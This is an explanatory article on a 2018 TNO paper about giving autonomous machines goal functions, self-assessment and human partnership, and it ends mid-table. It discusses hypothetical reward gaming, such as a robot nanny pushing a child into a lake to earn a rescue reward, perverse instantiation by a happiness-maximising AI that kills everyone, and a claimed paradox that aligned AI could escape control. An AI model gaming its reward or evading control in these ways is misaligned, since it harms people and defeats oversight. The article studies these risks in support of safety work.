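# "Telling autonomous systems what to do": Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx on goals and moral constraints for machines

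## The 2018 paper and its three requirements

*Telling autonomous systems what to do* (2018), by Peter Werkhoven, Leon Kester and Mark Neerincx, is an eight-page conference paper about how people can keep control of machines that act without constant supervision. The authors want people to give such machines goals, written as mathematical functions that include norms and moral values. They say the machines must also be able to judge their own condition and cooperate with people. All three worked at TNO, the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research, and presented the paper at the 36th European Conference on Cognitive Ergonomics, held in Utrecht from 5 to 7 September 2018. Cognitive ergonomics is the study of how to fit technology to the way people perceive, think and decide.

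Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx have different research backgrounds. Werkhoven, TNO's chief scientist and a professor at Utrecht University, studies human perception and interaction in computer-simulated worlds. TNO's profile page *Peter Werkhoven* also lists research on how to tell autonomous, perhaps superintelligent, systems what to do while keeping them aligned with human values. Kester had worked for years on networks of sensors that have to share scarce bandwidth and computing power. Neerincx also holds a post at Delft University of Technology. In a lecture, *Socio-Cognitive Engineering of Human-Agent Partnerships*, he describes the aim of the work as understanding and engineering collaboration between people and software agents. Much of the 2018 paper seems to combine Kester's line of research with Neerincx's.

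Two terms carry most of the argument. An autonomous system is a machine that performs tasks for extended periods without constant human support. A robot arm on an assembly line is reliable largely because engineers have prepared everything around it, whereas a self-driving car has to cope with whatever is on the road. (Kester and other TNO researchers later preferred "intelligent system", the term in Elands, Huizing and Kester's *Governing ethical and effective behaviour intelligent systems* (2019).)

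Meaningful human control is the requirement that people set the bounds of a machine's behaviour and remain answerable for it. The phrase comes from the political debate over autonomous weapons, where people worried that a machine might act when nobody was operating it. The TNO paper cites *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems* (2018), in which Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven proposed two conditions under which a person can control a machine without steering it. The system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. It must also be possible to trace the outcome of its operations back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

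### Why a procedure for every situation fails

Werkhoven and colleagues consider it unfeasible to control a machine directly by writing down what it should do in each situation, because the "state-action space", the set of all pairings of a situation with an action, would grow too large.

As an invented example, suppose that 20 yes-or-no conditions describe everything relevant to a delivery robot, such as whether it is raining, whether the battery is low, and whether a child is nearby. Those conditions combine into 2^20, or 1,048,576, different situations. If the robot has ten possible actions, its designers must specify 10,485,760 pairs of situation and action, and each further condition doubles that number.

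This count somewhat overstates the difficulty. A rule such as "stop if a child is nearby" covers 524,288 of those situations, and engineers write such rules all the time. But general rules can conflict, and somebody then has to settle the conflicts. Rules also can't refer to conditions that the people who wrote them never thought of. This second problem seems more serious for machines that work outside prepared surroundings, and it would remain even if computers could store a table of any size.

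The paper's abstract sets out three requirements in response, and the authors' other publications supply most of the engineering detail:

1. Machines should become self-aware, so that they can handle failures and unexpected situations when these arise.
2. People should take on a new role, supplying the machines with objectives or goal functions. These include rules, norms, constraints and moral values, and they specify the utility (roughly, the worth) of every possible outcome of a machine's actions.
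3. Machines should understand people's social, cognitive, affective and physical behaviour, and should be able to enter into partnerships with them.

Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx assign self-awareness to computer science and describe the other requirements as new challenges for cognitive ergonomics, the field of their audience in Utrecht. Although a goal function is a mathematical object, defining one involves ergonomists because somebody has to help people work out what they want and express it in a form that a machine can use.

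### Machines that assess and manage themselves

"Self-aware" is an engineering term here for two abilities, and does not imply consciousness. Self-assessment means determining how well the machine's own functions, including its sensors, algorithms and remaining energy, are performing relative to its goals. Self-management means changing its behaviour in response.

Kester and Ditzel (2014), in *Maximising Effectiveness of Distributed Mobile Observation Systems in Dynamic Situations*, had already described how to build such a system. Their model has four main functions: sensing, situation assessment (working out what is going on), situation management (deciding what to do about it) and acting. Communication and computing services support all four. The "situation" includes the system itself, so it covers a broken sensor as well as a storm. Each function has a "function manager", software meant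 to keep that function as effective as possible. Kester (2012) had earlier justified this extra layer in a set of slides, arguing that adaptivity is more efficient when a system has to perform in a wide variety of situations.

If a search robot's camera begins to fail, the robot first has to detect the fault. This is easy if the function manager can read the camera's internal state, but Kester and Ditzel point out that a function may run on dedicated hardware whose internals the manager cannot inspect. The manager then needs additional software to estimate the state, and the estimate may still be uncertain. For such cases they suggest a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard method for choosing actions when the true state is partly hidden.

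Next comes an estimate of what the robot can still do. For each adjustment that it could make, the manager predicts the new state of the function and the output that would follow. It then calculates a reward:

R = U − Cp − Cc

Here U is the utility of the new output to the part of the system that will use it, Cp is the cost of processing and Cc is the cost of communication. Delay may also reduce the value of the information.

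Finally, the manager selects the adjustment with the highest reward. This might mean processing different information, changing an algorithm's settings, switching to another algorithm or rearranging the function's internal parts. If none of these helps enough, the robot has to turn to a person. *Persistent Expectation Management in Human-Robot Teaming (WP5)* (Kruijff-Korbayová, Racioppa and colleagues, 2018) describes software of this kind from TRADR, a European project on disaster-response robots in which TNO took part. The software linked each task to the capabilities it required. Mapping a building, for instance, requires a working laser scanner, which smoke can disable. The software notified the team when it predicted that a blocked route, a failed function, a condition at the destination or a low battery would interfere with a task. In an exercise with firefighters, it predicted such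 problems successfully, and the participants found the notifications useful.

Two examples from Kester and Ditzel bear on the claim that self-aware machines can handle the unexpected. They report sea trials in which an underwater vehicle hunting for naval mines successfully adjusted its own survey pattern. This improved its chance of identifying objects correctly, and the main drawback was extra battery use. They also describe a method for an unmanned aircraft on a search mission. When the aircraft finds an object, it compares the value of a second look with the value of the other objects it would probably miss if it shortened its route to take that look.

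Both are real cases of self-management, but the designers had foreseen the choice in each and supplied the options, along with a model of what each would do. The TRADR team had likewise listed smoke and low batteries. None of this evidence directly tests a failure that nobody anticipated.

The method eases the explosion of situations because the delivery robot no longer needs a table with ten million entries. It only has to compare its ten actions in its current situation. Kester and Ditzel acknowledge that with a continuous or very large set of actions, calculating every reward is not feasible and the system has to approximate. The comparison is also only as accurate as the robot's model of its own workings.

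### Machines as partners

The third requirement concerns how the machine and the people around it interact. Werkhoven and colleagues mention explanations of task performance, joint goals and work agreements.

In *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022) distinguish transparency, telling a teammate what a robot is doing, from explainability, telling the teammate why. The statement "I am leaving the second floor" is transparent, and adding "because smoke has blinded my scanner" makes it explainable and lets a team leader judge whether the decision was a good one.

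A work agreement is an explicit arrangement between a person and a machine about who does what and under which conditions. In the same year as the Utrecht paper, *Improving Adaptive Human-Robot Cooperation through Work Agreements* (Mioch, Peeters and Neerincx, 2018) proposed a minimal set of six concepts for expressing such agreements formally: creditor, debtor, antecedent, consequent, lifespan and acceptance.

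The debtor is the party that makes a commitment to the creditor. The antecedent is the condition that triggers the commitment, and the consequent is the task that the debtor must then carry out or adopt as a goal. A lifespan can limit how long the commitment holds. For example, a robot might commit to sending its operator a photograph of every barrel it finds until the end of the mission. Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues distinguish an accepted agreement from an active one. The agreement is accepted once both parties have committed to the photographs, but it becomes active only when the robot finds a barrel. Adopting a task as a goal also gives "joint goals" a fairly concrete meaning, since a person's request becomes something that the robot itself pursues.

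The researchers built this framework into the TRADR system and tested it in two exercises in Rotterdam near the end of the project, at a fire brigade school in June 2017 and at an industrial training plant in November 2017. The agreements covered communication and the allocation of tasks, and team members could accept or change them during a mission. Mioch and colleagues report that the robot adapted as intended and that the tests led them to refine the framework. The firefighters agreed that explicit agreements with robotic teammates were important, but said that the right agreement depended on the mission, the task and the person. Team leaders differed in how they wanted the agreements set.

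The reported results are encouraging evidence that the framework can be built and that its users see why it is useful. They are weaker evidence that agreements improve a team's work, because they consist of observations and comments, with no comparison to a team without agreements.

The exercises also showed how far the machines were from understanding people. The robot timed its notifications according to how busy each team member was, but a human observer judged the workload and entered it into the database. Software meant to follow the team's spoken communication gave results that Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues call disappointing. It had little training data, and the users improvised in a language they did not speak fluently. Software for tracking the team's tasks failed to register when tasks started and stopped. In two missions, people entered 23% and 56% of the tasks and updates by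 hand. The researchers later estimated that the software would have captured 73% and 88% if it had worked as intended. The firefighters liked the idea of an automatic task list but warned that errors in it could cause confusion at a critical moment. Language technology has improved enormously since 2017, so the speech results are a poor guide to what is possible now, but the warning about errors is still relevant.

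Adjustable agreements conflict somewhat with meaningful human control. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) holds that designers should make clear from the start which functions belong to the system and which ones a person controls. A team that renegotiates its division of labour mid-mission appears to break that rule. The two are compatible if designers decide in advance which matters are open to agreement and who may change them. A 2021 thesis, *Designing Adjustable Work Agreements for Hybrid Intelligent Disaster Management*, partly does this with design patterns that set out the roles of a first responder, a team leader and a software agent in managing their agreements.

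### Where self-assessment falls short

A robot's agreement to search a building is worthless if the robot is wrong about being able to do it. Partnership therefore depends on the first requirement, but a machine can misjudge its own competence as easily as anything else. For example, smoke that disrupts a scanner may also cause errors in the software that checks the scanner.

Researchers have worked on this problem a good deal since 2018. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) develops a way for autonomous systems to calculate confidence in their own decisions. It follows an earlier survey in grouping the available methods into test-based, learning-based and knowledge-based ones. According to the paper, some competing methods assess either the likely outcome of a task or the quality of the machine's model of the world, but not both. A machine that checks only the outcomes its model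 predicts could be very confident on the basis of a poor model.

The same question now arises for language models. *Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness* (2025) presents a method for teaching agents built on such models when to correct themselves and when to look something up, which is close to the choice between reconfiguring and asking for help. The paper describes the work as preliminary and notes that the field has no specific definition of self-awareness. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tests whether a model knows the limits of its knowledge. The model answers a question and then, in a separate turn, says yes or no to whether it was able to answer correctly. The score is the share of these judgements that match the actual result. This score can be misleading, because a model that answers 95% of the questions correctly would get 95% for self-assessment by saying "yes" every time, and would miss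 every one of its own failures. Those failures are the cases in which a robot ought to ask for help.

*Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) responds differently, by making people part of the process. It argues that the people involved must reflect on their own choices too, and be aware of how the software reaches its decisions. The 2018 division of labour leaves self-awareness to computer scientists alone, but if this argument is right, others must share the job.

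A search robot could assess its own abilities perfectly and still not know which part of a building matters more. It might know that it can search the east wing in ten minutes or the west wing in fifteen, and that it has enough battery for only one, but it would need other information to judge which wing is more important. Judging whether the robot is competent also requires an outside standard, and the method in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* relies on human experts to help define one.

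Kester and Ditzel's formula has the same dependence. Each function manager gets its measure of utility from the function that uses its output, which gets its own from the next function along. This chain has to end in a value that the machine did not derive from its own state. The mine-hunting vehicle could trade battery power against correct identifications only because somebody had decided how much an identification was worth. A machine that managed itself very well but had a badly chosen measure of utility would just pursue the wrong thing more effectively. Werkhoven and colleagues leave that choice to people, who are to express it as a goal function.

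## How a goal function directs a machine

A goal function combines several goals into one score, so that a machine can compare the results of its possible actions. Elands and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose goals are a short journey, a comfortable passenger, little harm to the environment and safety on the road. Each goal is weighted by its importance. Elands and colleagues want the machine to decide as qualified people would in the same situation if they had enough time and the relevant information. Critics can therefore fault a goal function by finding cases in which it leads to a choice that such people would reject.

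### From a situation to an action

The machine goes through five steps:

1. It estimates the present state of the world, including its own condition.
2. It predicts the possible results of each available action and how likely they are.
3. It scores each result on every goal, multiplies the scores by the goals' weights and adds them up.
4. It combines the totals for an action's possible results into one value.
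5. It carries out the action with the highest value.

If the machine averages the possible results according to their probability, the value of an action is:

V(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × Σᵢ wᵢ gᵢ(s′)

Here s is the current state, a is an action and s′ is a possible result. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to that result, gᵢ(s′) is the result's score on goal i, and wᵢ is the weight of that goal. The weights add up to 1.

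Suppose that the car can take one of two routes and that the result of each is certain, so that probabilities play no part yet. In this invented example, scores run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best):

| Goal | Route A | Route B | Speed-first weights | Safety-first weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Comfort | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Environment | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
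| Safety | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

With the speed-first weights, Route A scores (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.7) + (0.1 × 0.6) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.79 and Route B scores 0.66, so the car takes Route A. With the safety-first weights, Route A scores 0.62 and Route B scores 0.75, so the same car on the same roads takes Route B.

Changing the weights is this easy only if the goal function is a separate part of the machine. *Orthogonality is expensive*, an online essay about AI design, describes a fully separated system in which a world model predicts consequences, a reward function ranks them and a planner finds the best plan. Engineers can replace any of these parts without changing the others. The essay notes that current learning systems are not always so neatly divided. For example, in "model-free" reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions lead to high reward, without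 a separate model of their consequences. The goals then shape everything the system learns, so changing the weights generally requires retraining.

With a plain weighted sum, some sensible compromises can also never get the highest total. For example, if only time and safety count, one route might score 0.9 on time and 0.3 on safety, a second 0.3 on time and 0.9 on safety, and a third 0.58 on both. For any weights that add up to 1, the third route totals 0.58 and at least one of the others totals 0.6 or more.

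Designers can correct this by reshaping the scores before adding them. In *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (2019), Nadisha-Marie Aliman of Utrecht University and Kester allow for "preference functions" that may be linear, concave or convex. A concave function gives less credit for the same improvement when the score is already higher. If the designers take the square roots of the scores and weight both goals equally, the balanced route wins by 0.76 to 0.75.

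### When results are uncertain

Now suppose that Route A crosses a bridge with a 10% chance of closure. A closure would cut the route's time score from 0.9 to 0.1 and, with the speed-first weights, its total from 0.79 to 0.31. The expected value of Route A is (0.9 × 0.79) + (0.1 × 0.31) = 0.742, which is still higher than Route B's certain 0.66. Elands and colleagues mention another method, judging each action by its worst possible result. With that method, the car compares Route A's 0.31 with Route B's 0.66 and takes Route B.

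The two calculations use the same weights and predictions, so somebody also has to choose an attitude to risk. A car that uses expected value prefers Route A until the chance of closure exceeds about 27%, while one that plans for the worst case takes Route B even if that chance is one in a million.

Neither method is safe to use everywhere. Nearly every drive could end in a fatal crash, and if the car counts that possibility, all routes have much the same worst case, so comparing worst cases gives no guidance. Expected value can give rare disasters too little weight. On a scale from 0 to 1, a 1-in-10,000 chance of a fatal crash lowers a route's value by at most 0.0001, which a slightly faster journey easily offsets. Designers who want rare disasters to influence the car's choice need a scale that extends far below zero or a separate limit on risk.

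### Weights and rules

The main alternative Elands and colleagues consider is a normative approach, in which engineers build laws and ethical norms into the machine as rules. They acknowledge that people can easily read rules and can generally tell when a machine has broken one. A total utility of 0.79 would not be as clear to a passenger. But they object that rules don't cover every situation, and that a conflict between rules can be settled only by trading off the utilities of the actions.

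Their point about conflicts between rules is somewhat overstated, because legislators can rank rules in advance, as traffic law does when a police officer's signal overrides a red light. Ranking works less well when the answer should depend on how much is at stake. On a narrow road, a car may have to cross a solid line to leave a cyclist enough room. Most people would accept crossing it by a few centimetres when nothing is coming, but not by a metre into oncoming traffic. Weights can express that difference more easily than a fixed ranking.

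However, with weights, a large enough gain on one goal can offset a loss on another. With the speed-first weights, a rise of 0.1 in the time score makes up for a fall of 0.6 in the safety score. Elands and colleagues therefore suggest that designers could combine the two approaches and hard-code some rules as a "red line". Aliman and Kester likewise allow legal rules and norms to constrain the function. If the car must reject any route that scores below 0.6 for safety, it rules out Route A before applying the weights.

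Such limits may exclude the highest-scoring solution. Elands and colleagues accept this because they expect people to trust the machine more and understand its behaviour faster. This seems reasonable for a small number of serious harms, but the limits need careful wording. Every route carries some risk, so a rule against any chance of injury would prevent the car from driving at all. The designers have to specify what probability of a breach is acceptable, which is itself a trade-off, and what the car should do if every available action breaks a limit.

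### The utility of "every possible outcome"

Werkhoven and colleagues require the utility of every possible outcome. Listing these utilities one by one would bring back the problem of having too many situations to cover. A formula avoids this, since four scoring functions and four weights are enough to give a value to any journey. But the formula covers only the features its designers chose. Two journeys with the same scores for time, comfort, environment and safety get the same total even if one of them cuts through a funeral procession.

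Describing outcomes is hard even when the goal is trivial. *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022), a blog essay, imagines somebody trying to write a utility function for a machine that maximises the number of paperclips in the far future. The function outputs a number, but the hard part is specifying what kind of description of the world it takes as input. The designers of the car face the same difficulty with comfort, because no sensor measures it directly.

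Kester has since accepted that people cannot fully meet the demand. In *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, Aliman and Kester (2019) write that it is not feasible to elicit utilities for every possible future scenario, and that people can only approximate an ethical goal function, one that encodes a society's legal and moral values. *Bounded Alignment* (2025), a position paper on hypothetical machines with general intelligence, argues further that such a machine's behaviour would emerge from its interaction with an extremely complex environment, which limits what anyone can anticipate.

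Aliman and Kester (2022), in *Moral programming*, add that people often respond to a moral problem by creating an option nobody had considered, whereas a moral model built into a machine generally assumes that its designers know the options, parameters or outcomes in advance. They call such models heuristic and expect people to keep updating them. The function can still meet a weaker version of the 2018 demand by returning a value for every outcome the machine can represent. The machine can then always compare its options, but the values may be wrong.

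### Perverse instantiation and Augmented Utilitarianism

Wrong values are particularly dangerous in a machine that is good at finding high scores. Perverse instantiation means meeting a goal literally in a way that the people who set it would reject. Aliman and Kester take an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a machine given the goal of making all people happy kills everyone, so that no unhappy people remain. A more capable planner makes such results more likely because it searches more options and finds more cases where the score departs from what people meant.

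Aliman and Kester identify two mistakes behind such cases. One is a poor measure of the goal. Happiness is only part of well-being, and some psychologists also measure engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. But a better measure does not solve the problem in this example, because a machine told to make all people flourish could kill everyone by the same logic.

Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx call the other mistake the "perspectival fallacy of utility assignment". The people who write the function score only the condition of future people, as if they were remote observers, and leave out their own reaction to the events that lead there, even though they would be horrified by the killing and would call the plan perverse.

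The remedy is to change what the function scores. Classical utilitarianism judges an action by the happiness it produces, and so assigns a utility U(s′) to the outcome alone. Aliman and Kester instead propose:

Uₓ(s, a, s′) = vₓ(mₓ((s, a, s′), Bₓ, Pₓ, Eₓ))

This function gives person x's score for a whole transition, from a starting state s through an action a to an outcome s′. Here mₓ is the person's mental state when considering the transition, and vₓ converts that mental state into a number. The mental state depends on sensations from the body (Bₓ), past experience (Pₓ) and information from the surroundings (Eₓ). With this function, killing everyone gets a terrible score because the evaluators consider the killing as well as the empty world that follows.

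Researchers outside TNO have also found that scoring states alone can reward harmful behaviour. Yun, Oren and Croitoru (2022), in *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction*, imagine a robot nanny that might push a child into a lake to earn the reward for a rescue. In their formal version, a rescued child is worth 0.5 and a child in the water −0.2, so a robot that adds up the values gains 0.3 each time it repeats the cycle. Averaging the values removes this gain but does not penalise the push, since the average is 0.15 both for a single rescue and for a rescue followed by a push and another rescue.

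Yun and colleagues define two new functions that take some account of responsibility. Both give 0 to the single rescue, and they give −0.1 and −0.05 respectively to the longer sequence. However, the researchers argue that several ways of combining the values fail to capture every property one might want. Scoring the transitions would stop the robot only if the penalty for the push exceeded the reward for the rescue, or if the description of the starting state recorded who had put the child in the water.

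Scoring transitions is central to Augmented Utilitarianism, Aliman and Kester's framework for writing ethical goal functions. The framework has five elements:

- Society chooses a scientific measure of what it ultimately wants. The authors suggest well-being as a reasonable candidate.
- Utility depends on the evaluator's mental state, and therefore on the whole transition.
- Technology helps to reduce bias. People are poor at predicting how they will feel about a future situation, so the authors would let them experience it in a virtual-reality simulation before scoring it.
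- Society revises its functions, and if necessary the final goal, as knowledge and values change.
- The framework combines the concerns of several ethical theories. It considers the agent, as virtue ethics does, the action, as duty-based ethics does, and the outcome, as utilitarianism does, and it adds the person who makes the judgement.

The framework is meant to help a society work out what it should want a machine to do, given the society's own measure of utility. Despite its name, the framework is not a theory of what people ought to do.

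Augmented Utilitarianism handles the familiar examples of perverse instantiation, but mostly by moving the problem to eliciting people's judgements, which becomes a much larger task. A world with 1,000 states and ten actions has 1,000 outcomes but up to 10 million transitions, and evaluators may disagree about each one. Aliman and Kester say that asking people to score transitions would not scale. Their practical version returns to weights, which each person assigns to groups of measurable parameters. This brings back much of the original risk, because people can't have judged a plan that nobody imagined, and the function can score it only through the parameters that somebody thought to include.

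Aliman and Kester recognise a similar danger. They treat aligning machines with human values partly as a security problem, in which an attacker who knows people's moral intuitions looks for cases that the goal function scores wrongly. A planner searching for the highest score could find the same cases without an attacker. Aliman and Kester leave the first experiments to future work, so it is unclear how many of these errors their approach would remove.

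### Values that resist a single score

Some critics doubt that one function can represent human values. Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018) starts from the difficulty of pursuing several goals that cannot be reduced to each other. A utility function puts all outcomes in a single order. Philosophers who compare populations of different sizes have proved that no such order can satisfy certain sets of ethical requirements, even though each requirement seems hard to give up.

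Suppose a function adds up everyone's welfare. Ten billion people with 100 units of welfare each have a total of 1,000 billion. A population of 10,000 billion people whose lives are barely worth living, with 1 unit each, has a total of 10,000 billion and so ranks higher. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Other formulas avoid it, but the impossibility theorems imply that they must violate some other requirement. Eckersley concludes that machines that make high-stakes decisions should not have a fixed utility function.

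The paper's alternative is to make the objectives uncertain. Designers could use a partial order, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, or spread probabilities over several complete orders. The theorems then set a minimum on the uncertainty. If n requirements cannot all hold together, every complete order violates at least one of them. The probabilities of violating each requirement must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one requirement has a probability of 1/n or more of being violated, which is 25% or more with four requirements.

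Aliman and Kester agree that the theorems make goal functions that depend only on outcomes a safety risk, but they argue that the theorems do not apply to functions that depend on the evaluator's mental state. How evaluators rank two populations, for example, can depend on which one they start in. People who already live in a larger population might find it repugnant to prefer a smaller, happier one, because the change could involve mass death.

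This reply removes conflicts that come from comparing populations without considering how one turns into the other, but others remain. For one person in one starting state, Uₓ still gives each option a number, which puts the options in a single order. If that person prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, no set of numbers can reproduce those preferences, whether they are assigned to outcomes or to transitions. The theorems about populations have little direct relevance to a car choosing between two routes, but they could matter a great deal for a machine that advises on public policy, another use Aliman and Kester have in mind.

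In their 2022 chapter, Aliman and Kester accept uncertain objectives provided the machine turns to a person when it cannot rank the options. They compare letting the machine resolve moral uncertainty by itself to throwing dice, and object that it obscures who is accountable and excludes people from the decision. They also argue that a person might think of a new solution at that moment, which a present-day machine could not do. Unlike the argument about accountability, this one depends on the state of the technology.

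A machine that is supposed to consult people also needs a way to recognise when to do so. In *The Hard Part Is ∆*, Hughes and Nguyen (2026) propose a procedure for systems such as chatbots. They use ∆ for situations where improving one value predictably worsens another beyond a set tolerance. In the car example, switching from Route A to Route B raises safety by 0.4 and lowers the time score by 0.3. With a tolerance of 0.2 for each, the system would register a conflict.

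The system then checks whether better measurement would remove the conflict. If a more accurate traffic forecast would show that Route B was just as fast, the engineers would need to improve the forecast. If the conflict remained, the system would apply hard limits first and then, if necessary, a weighted sum. These weights express confidence in different moral theories, and Hughes and Nguyen note that changing them from 90% and 10% to 70% and 30% can reverse a decision. Before adding the theories' scores, the system must convert them to a common scale, and the choice of scale can also affect the result.

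Hughes and Nguyen also allow for cases in which no exchange rate between two values seems right. They would treat a conflict this way when small changes to the weights alter the preferred option. Weights of 0.4, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.3, halfway between the two sets in the table, give both routes a score of 0.705, so a tiny change in the weights can determine which route is preferred. The system should then keep to its hard limits and require a minimum level of every value. It should also report that there is no determinate answer, and either offer a few options or refer the decision to a higher authority. A near-tie is weak evidence of a deep conflict, since two almost identical routes would also score nearly the same, but the earlier test for large gains and losses should exclude most of those cases.

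The proposal is at an early stage. Its small benchmark checks whether a system follows the procedure, and Hughes and Nguyen leave the comparison with human moral judgements to future work. People also have to set the tolerances, the limits and the confidence in each theory, much as they set the weights for the car.

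## Who sets the goals and how they are revised

Werkhoven and colleagues give the job of setting goals to "humans" in general, but a city council, a car manufacturer and a passenger would probably choose different weights for the same self-driving car. A year later, in *Orthogonality-based disentanglement of responsibilities for ethical intelligent systems* (2019), Aliman, Kester, Werkhoven and Yampolskiy made a more specific proposal, which was to separate responsibility for a machine's values from responsibility for its ability to solve problems.

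### Separating values from ability

The title refers to philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. If the thesis is true, a machine will not adopt good values simply by becoming more intelligent.

Aliman and colleagues use a similar idea to divide work between manufacturers and legislatures, so that neither has to do the other's job. They put a machine's problem-solving ability on one axis and its ethical ability, which depends on human values encoded as numbers, on the other. A manufacturer moves a car along the first axis by building a better route planner, and a legislature moves it along the second by giving more weight to the safety of cyclists.

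In their 2022 chapter, Aliman and Kester describe how this could work for machines used in public. The organisation that operates the machine supplies the encoded values, within limits set by law. The manufacturer tests safety and security before deployment and throughout the machine's life. The machine provides information about alternative actions, which auditors and courts can examine later.

The chapter also distinguishes this proposal from Bostrom's thesis. Aliman and Kester need only one type of machine in which people can freely combine goals and ability, so a design that did not allow this would not undermine their proposal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online explanation of Bostrom's idea, mentions one such design, a theoretical agent called AIXI-tl. It can pursue only direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal. A legislature could tell it to avoid sensor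 readings that indicate injuries, but not to avoid the injuries themselves.

Aliman and Kester need a single design that accepts many different goals, so that a legislature can change the goals of cars already on the road. Bostrom's thesis doesn't require this, since it could be true even if every combination of goals and ability required its own specially built machine.

### What changed after 2018

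In both papers, people set the goal functions. Both also call for self-aware machines, but for different reasons. In the 2018 paper, self-awareness is meant to help machines handle failures and unexpected situations. The 2019 paper presents self-aware systems as ones that can reliably keep to the goals people give them.

The 2019 paper also treats two problems together: how to keep a capable machine under human control, and how to align its goals with human values. Aliman and Kester later gave up much of this ambition. Their 2022 chapter describes an "AI safety paradox", in which people cannot both control and align the same entity. Alignment, as they define it, requires a machine to understand moral explanations. They say present-day AI can't do this, so people can try to control it but can't truly align it. A machine that did understand them might come to share people's values, but people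 could not control it in the long term, just as they cannot control one another.

The paradox depends on a demanding definition of alignment. A car that brakes for cyclists because of a weight in a formula is aligned enough for the cyclists' purposes. The claim that AI cannot create or understand explanations looks much less certain now than in 2022. If it is wrong, the paper's own argument implies that control will become harder.

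The idea of regularly revising the goals seems to date from 2019. The 2018 abstract includes no procedure for this. In their paper on Augmented Utilitarianism, Aliman and Kester cite the 2018 paper for ethical goal functions and self-awareness, but for the "socio-technological feedback loop" they cite only their own article, *Transformative AI Governance and AI-Empowered Ethical Enhancement Through Preemptive Simulations* (2019). They argue there that advanced AI forces a society to state its ethical views in a form machines can use, and that doing so could also change the society.

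Partnership between people and machines almost disappears in the 2019 paper on disentanglement. Its abstract mentions no work agreements or joint goals, and Neerincx, who had worked on both, was not an author.

### The feedback loop step by step

Aliman and Kester justify the loop with the philosopher Karl Popper's view that all knowledge is fallible. If people can always be wrong about morality, nobody can prove that the first goal function is right, and a society needs only a reasonable starting point that it can easily change. The four people who wrote the disentanglement paper also contributed to *Error-Correction for AI Safety* (Aliman, Elands and colleagues, 2020), which looks for a minimal common basis for a field with conflicting positions.

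Suppose that a city wants to admit delivery robots. In this invented example, the loop has five steps:

1. The council states its values. It wants quick deliveries and clear pavements.
2. Specialists encode these values as rules, a utility function or some other format that a machine can read. They can also draw on existing laws or international norms.
3. The council tests the result in a simulation. The simulated robots keep the pavements clear by driving in the bicycle lane, so the specialists add the safety of cyclists.
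4. The robots start work in one district and people observe what happens. The robots avoid a street with a school all day, although it is crowded only twice, and the residents get their parcels late.
5. The council revises the function, and its aims if necessary, and the process starts again.

Aliman and Kester suggest that simulations could also let different moral views compete, so that people learn more about their own values. They hope this will improve a society ethically, but revising the goals can also make things worse. If the council receives fewer complaints in the second year, the robots may be behaving better, or people in wheelchairs may have stopped using the pavements, so somebody has to look for people who no longer appear in the data.

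Slow revision is another problem. In *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, Aliman and Kester compare updates of the goal function to votes held at regular intervals in a democracy. If 1,000 robots each make 500 decisions a day, they will make 182.5 million decisions between annual updates. In 2022 Aliman and Kester warned that central regulation could fall behind technological progress. They also cited the mathematician Norbert Wiener's example of an automated bottle factory that bankrupts its owner by making unsaleable bottles for six months before the owner learns that it should have stopped.

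They therefore describe a smaller loop between the machine and its users. They think it could work better if the machine took account of users' physical state as well as their instructions, for example by monitoring physiological arousal, and if users received clearer information about the machine's state. This restores part of the partnership that was missing in 2019. But a faster loop still can't reverse a fatal accident, so the council would need strict limits from the first day, when it knows least about how the robots behave.

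### Policy by simulation

The paper on Augmented Utilitarianism cites the 2018 paper for an "AI-aided policy-by-simulation approach". In this approach, policymakers use a computer model to predict a policy's effects before adopting it. The council could, for example, simulate a ban on robots during school hours and compare the predicted injuries and delays with those under the current rules. A goal function could then score the results, much as it scores a car's possible routes.

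Werkhoven was also involved in a larger project of this kind. On 29 August 2018, a week before the conference in Utrecht, the University of Amsterdam and TNO signed a letter of intent for a partnership called "Policy by Simulation". In the university's announcement, *Partnership between UvA IAS and TNO to get a grip on complexity*, Werkhoven says that data and smart algorithms already help find patterns, but researchers also need models of causal relations.

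This distinction matters because a pattern may not hold after a policy changes. The UvA Institute for Advanced Study's *PolSim one year celebration* (2019) summarises a thesis on whether social media influences sustainable consumption. The thesis found evidence of "Granger causality" for some combinations of variables, meaning that past values of one variable help to predict another. It rightly urges caution about this result. Interest in the environment might first increase posts about sustainable products and later sales. The posts would then predict the sales, but a government campaign that produced more posts might not increase sales.

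A simulation used in the feedback loop has the same weakness. If it assumes that children will keep walking the same route to school after the robots arrive, it may predict the wrong number of injuries even if the council has chosen its values well.

### Combining a society's values

People also have to agree on the values, or at least on how to proceed when they disagree. Aliman and Kester cite the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people how self-driving cars should act in unavoidable accidents and found that the answers varied substantially across cultures. In their paper on requisite variety, they acknowledge that nobody had yet specified how to aggregate ethical goal functions for a whole society, and they offer only a possible method based on an approximate version of the function.

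The choice of method can decide the result. Suppose that 90 residents give robots on the pavement a score of 0.6 and robots on the road 0.5, while ten wheelchair users give them 0 and 0.8:

| Method | Pavement | Road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90 votes | 10 votes | Pavement |
| Average score | 0.54 | 0.53 | Pavement |
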